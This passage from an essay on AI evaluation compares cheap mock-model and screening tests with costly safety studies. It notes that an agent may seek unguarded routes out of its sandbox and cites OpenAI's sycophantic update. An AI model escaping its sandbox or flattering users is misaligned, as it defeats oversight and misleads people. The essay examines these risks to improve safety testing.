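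Cheap tests can examine more than single functions. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a group from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes tests that use an agent's trace, a record of each step it took. A mock model supplies a fixed reply, the agent's real software acts on it, and the test compares the trace with what should have happened. For example, a team could have the mock model request a bank transfer, then check that the software asked a person for approval before making it. Such tests can run on every change and stop the release pipeline if they fail. Kohl and colleagues argue that tests of the whole agent from the user's point of view are expensive, hard to automate and poor at locating the cause of a failure.

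The payments company Block divides the work similarly. Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* explains that its CI uses mock models and recorded sessions but never a live model, which would be "too expensive, too slow, and too flaky". Benchmarks with live models run on demand, several times each, and developers check whether the success rate has fallen. For subjective qualities, such as how good a summary is, a model judge grades each answer three times and the majority decides.

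Infrastructure clearly decides which tests can block a change in Block's arrangement. It is much less clear that the mock tests crowd out the live benchmarks, because the benchmarks still exist and the mock tests make their results easier to interpret. If the mock tests pass and the benchmark score falls, the developers can look first at the model or the prompt. The weak point is that the benchmarks run only "on demand", so they can go unused for months, though that could also happen on a project without mock tests.

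Quick screens can also make deep studies affordable. Suppose a developer has 50 snapshots of a model, and one has acquired a dangerous ability. A study that would certainly reveal the ability costs $50,000 per snapshot, so studying all 50 would cost $2.5 million. With $275,000, the developer could study five snapshots at random, with a 10% chance of including the dangerous one. Or it could spend $25,000 running a $500 screen on every snapshot, then use the rest to study the five that look most worrying. If the screen has an 80% chance of placing the dangerous snapshot among those five, the developer has an 80% chance of finding it with the same budget.

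Even a worthless screen does little harm in this example. If it picked five snapshots at random, the developer would waste $25,000 but still have a 10% chance of finding the dangerous one. The main danger is that people will treat the 45 snapshots it didn't pick as safe.

### When a cheap score replaces a costly study

Substitution can happen even with enough money and a sound test, because someone can treat a passing score as an answer to a larger question. In the sandbox example, the test shows that one route out of the folder is closed, but an agent may have others, such as a browser that saves downloads or a plugin with its own access to files. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of their 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, so protecting one route might not protect another. A manager who sees a green mark next to "sandbox test" could easily conclude that the agent can't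 get out.

Adding more tests that need few resources would help with this. Dai and colleagues recommend one for every route by which an agent can do something powerful, designed to fail if someone removes the protection on that route. But such tests of the software can't answer questions about the model's behavior. Even if developers close every route they know about, they still don't learn whether the agent will look for one they don't know about.

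The published policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow automated tests to replace more meaningful ones, because a reassuring automated score can end an inquiry even if it resulted from a small token budget or a refusal. In biology, the error can go the other way, since written tests have suggested more danger than laboratory work has. That kind of error is more likely to be found, because an alarming score usually leads to more study.

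The clearest documented case of a cheap check crowding out a meaningful one is OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company released after giving more weight to good results from a test of users' approval than to expert testers' doubts. No public record shows a company canceling an expensive safety study because a cheaper test gave good results. Such a decision would rarely become public, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

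Cheap tests don't inevitably end an inquiry. When Anthropic's automated tests stopped being informative, it added staff surveys and extra precautions, and it ran human trials in biology alongside the automated tests. Whether a cheap test ends the inquiry depends on what the rules require after a reassuring result, and a company can change those rules without spending less on cheap tests.

Substitution is therefore a more serious risk than displacement, though how common it is remains unknown. A developer can measure it in its own process by sometimes running the costly study on a model that passed the cheap screen. Even a few such checks can expose a bad screen by finding dangerous abilities it missed, but a few reassuring results don't prove that the screen works. If the costly study finds nothing dangerous in ten randomly chosen models that passed, as many as 26% of the models that pass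 could still be dangerous.
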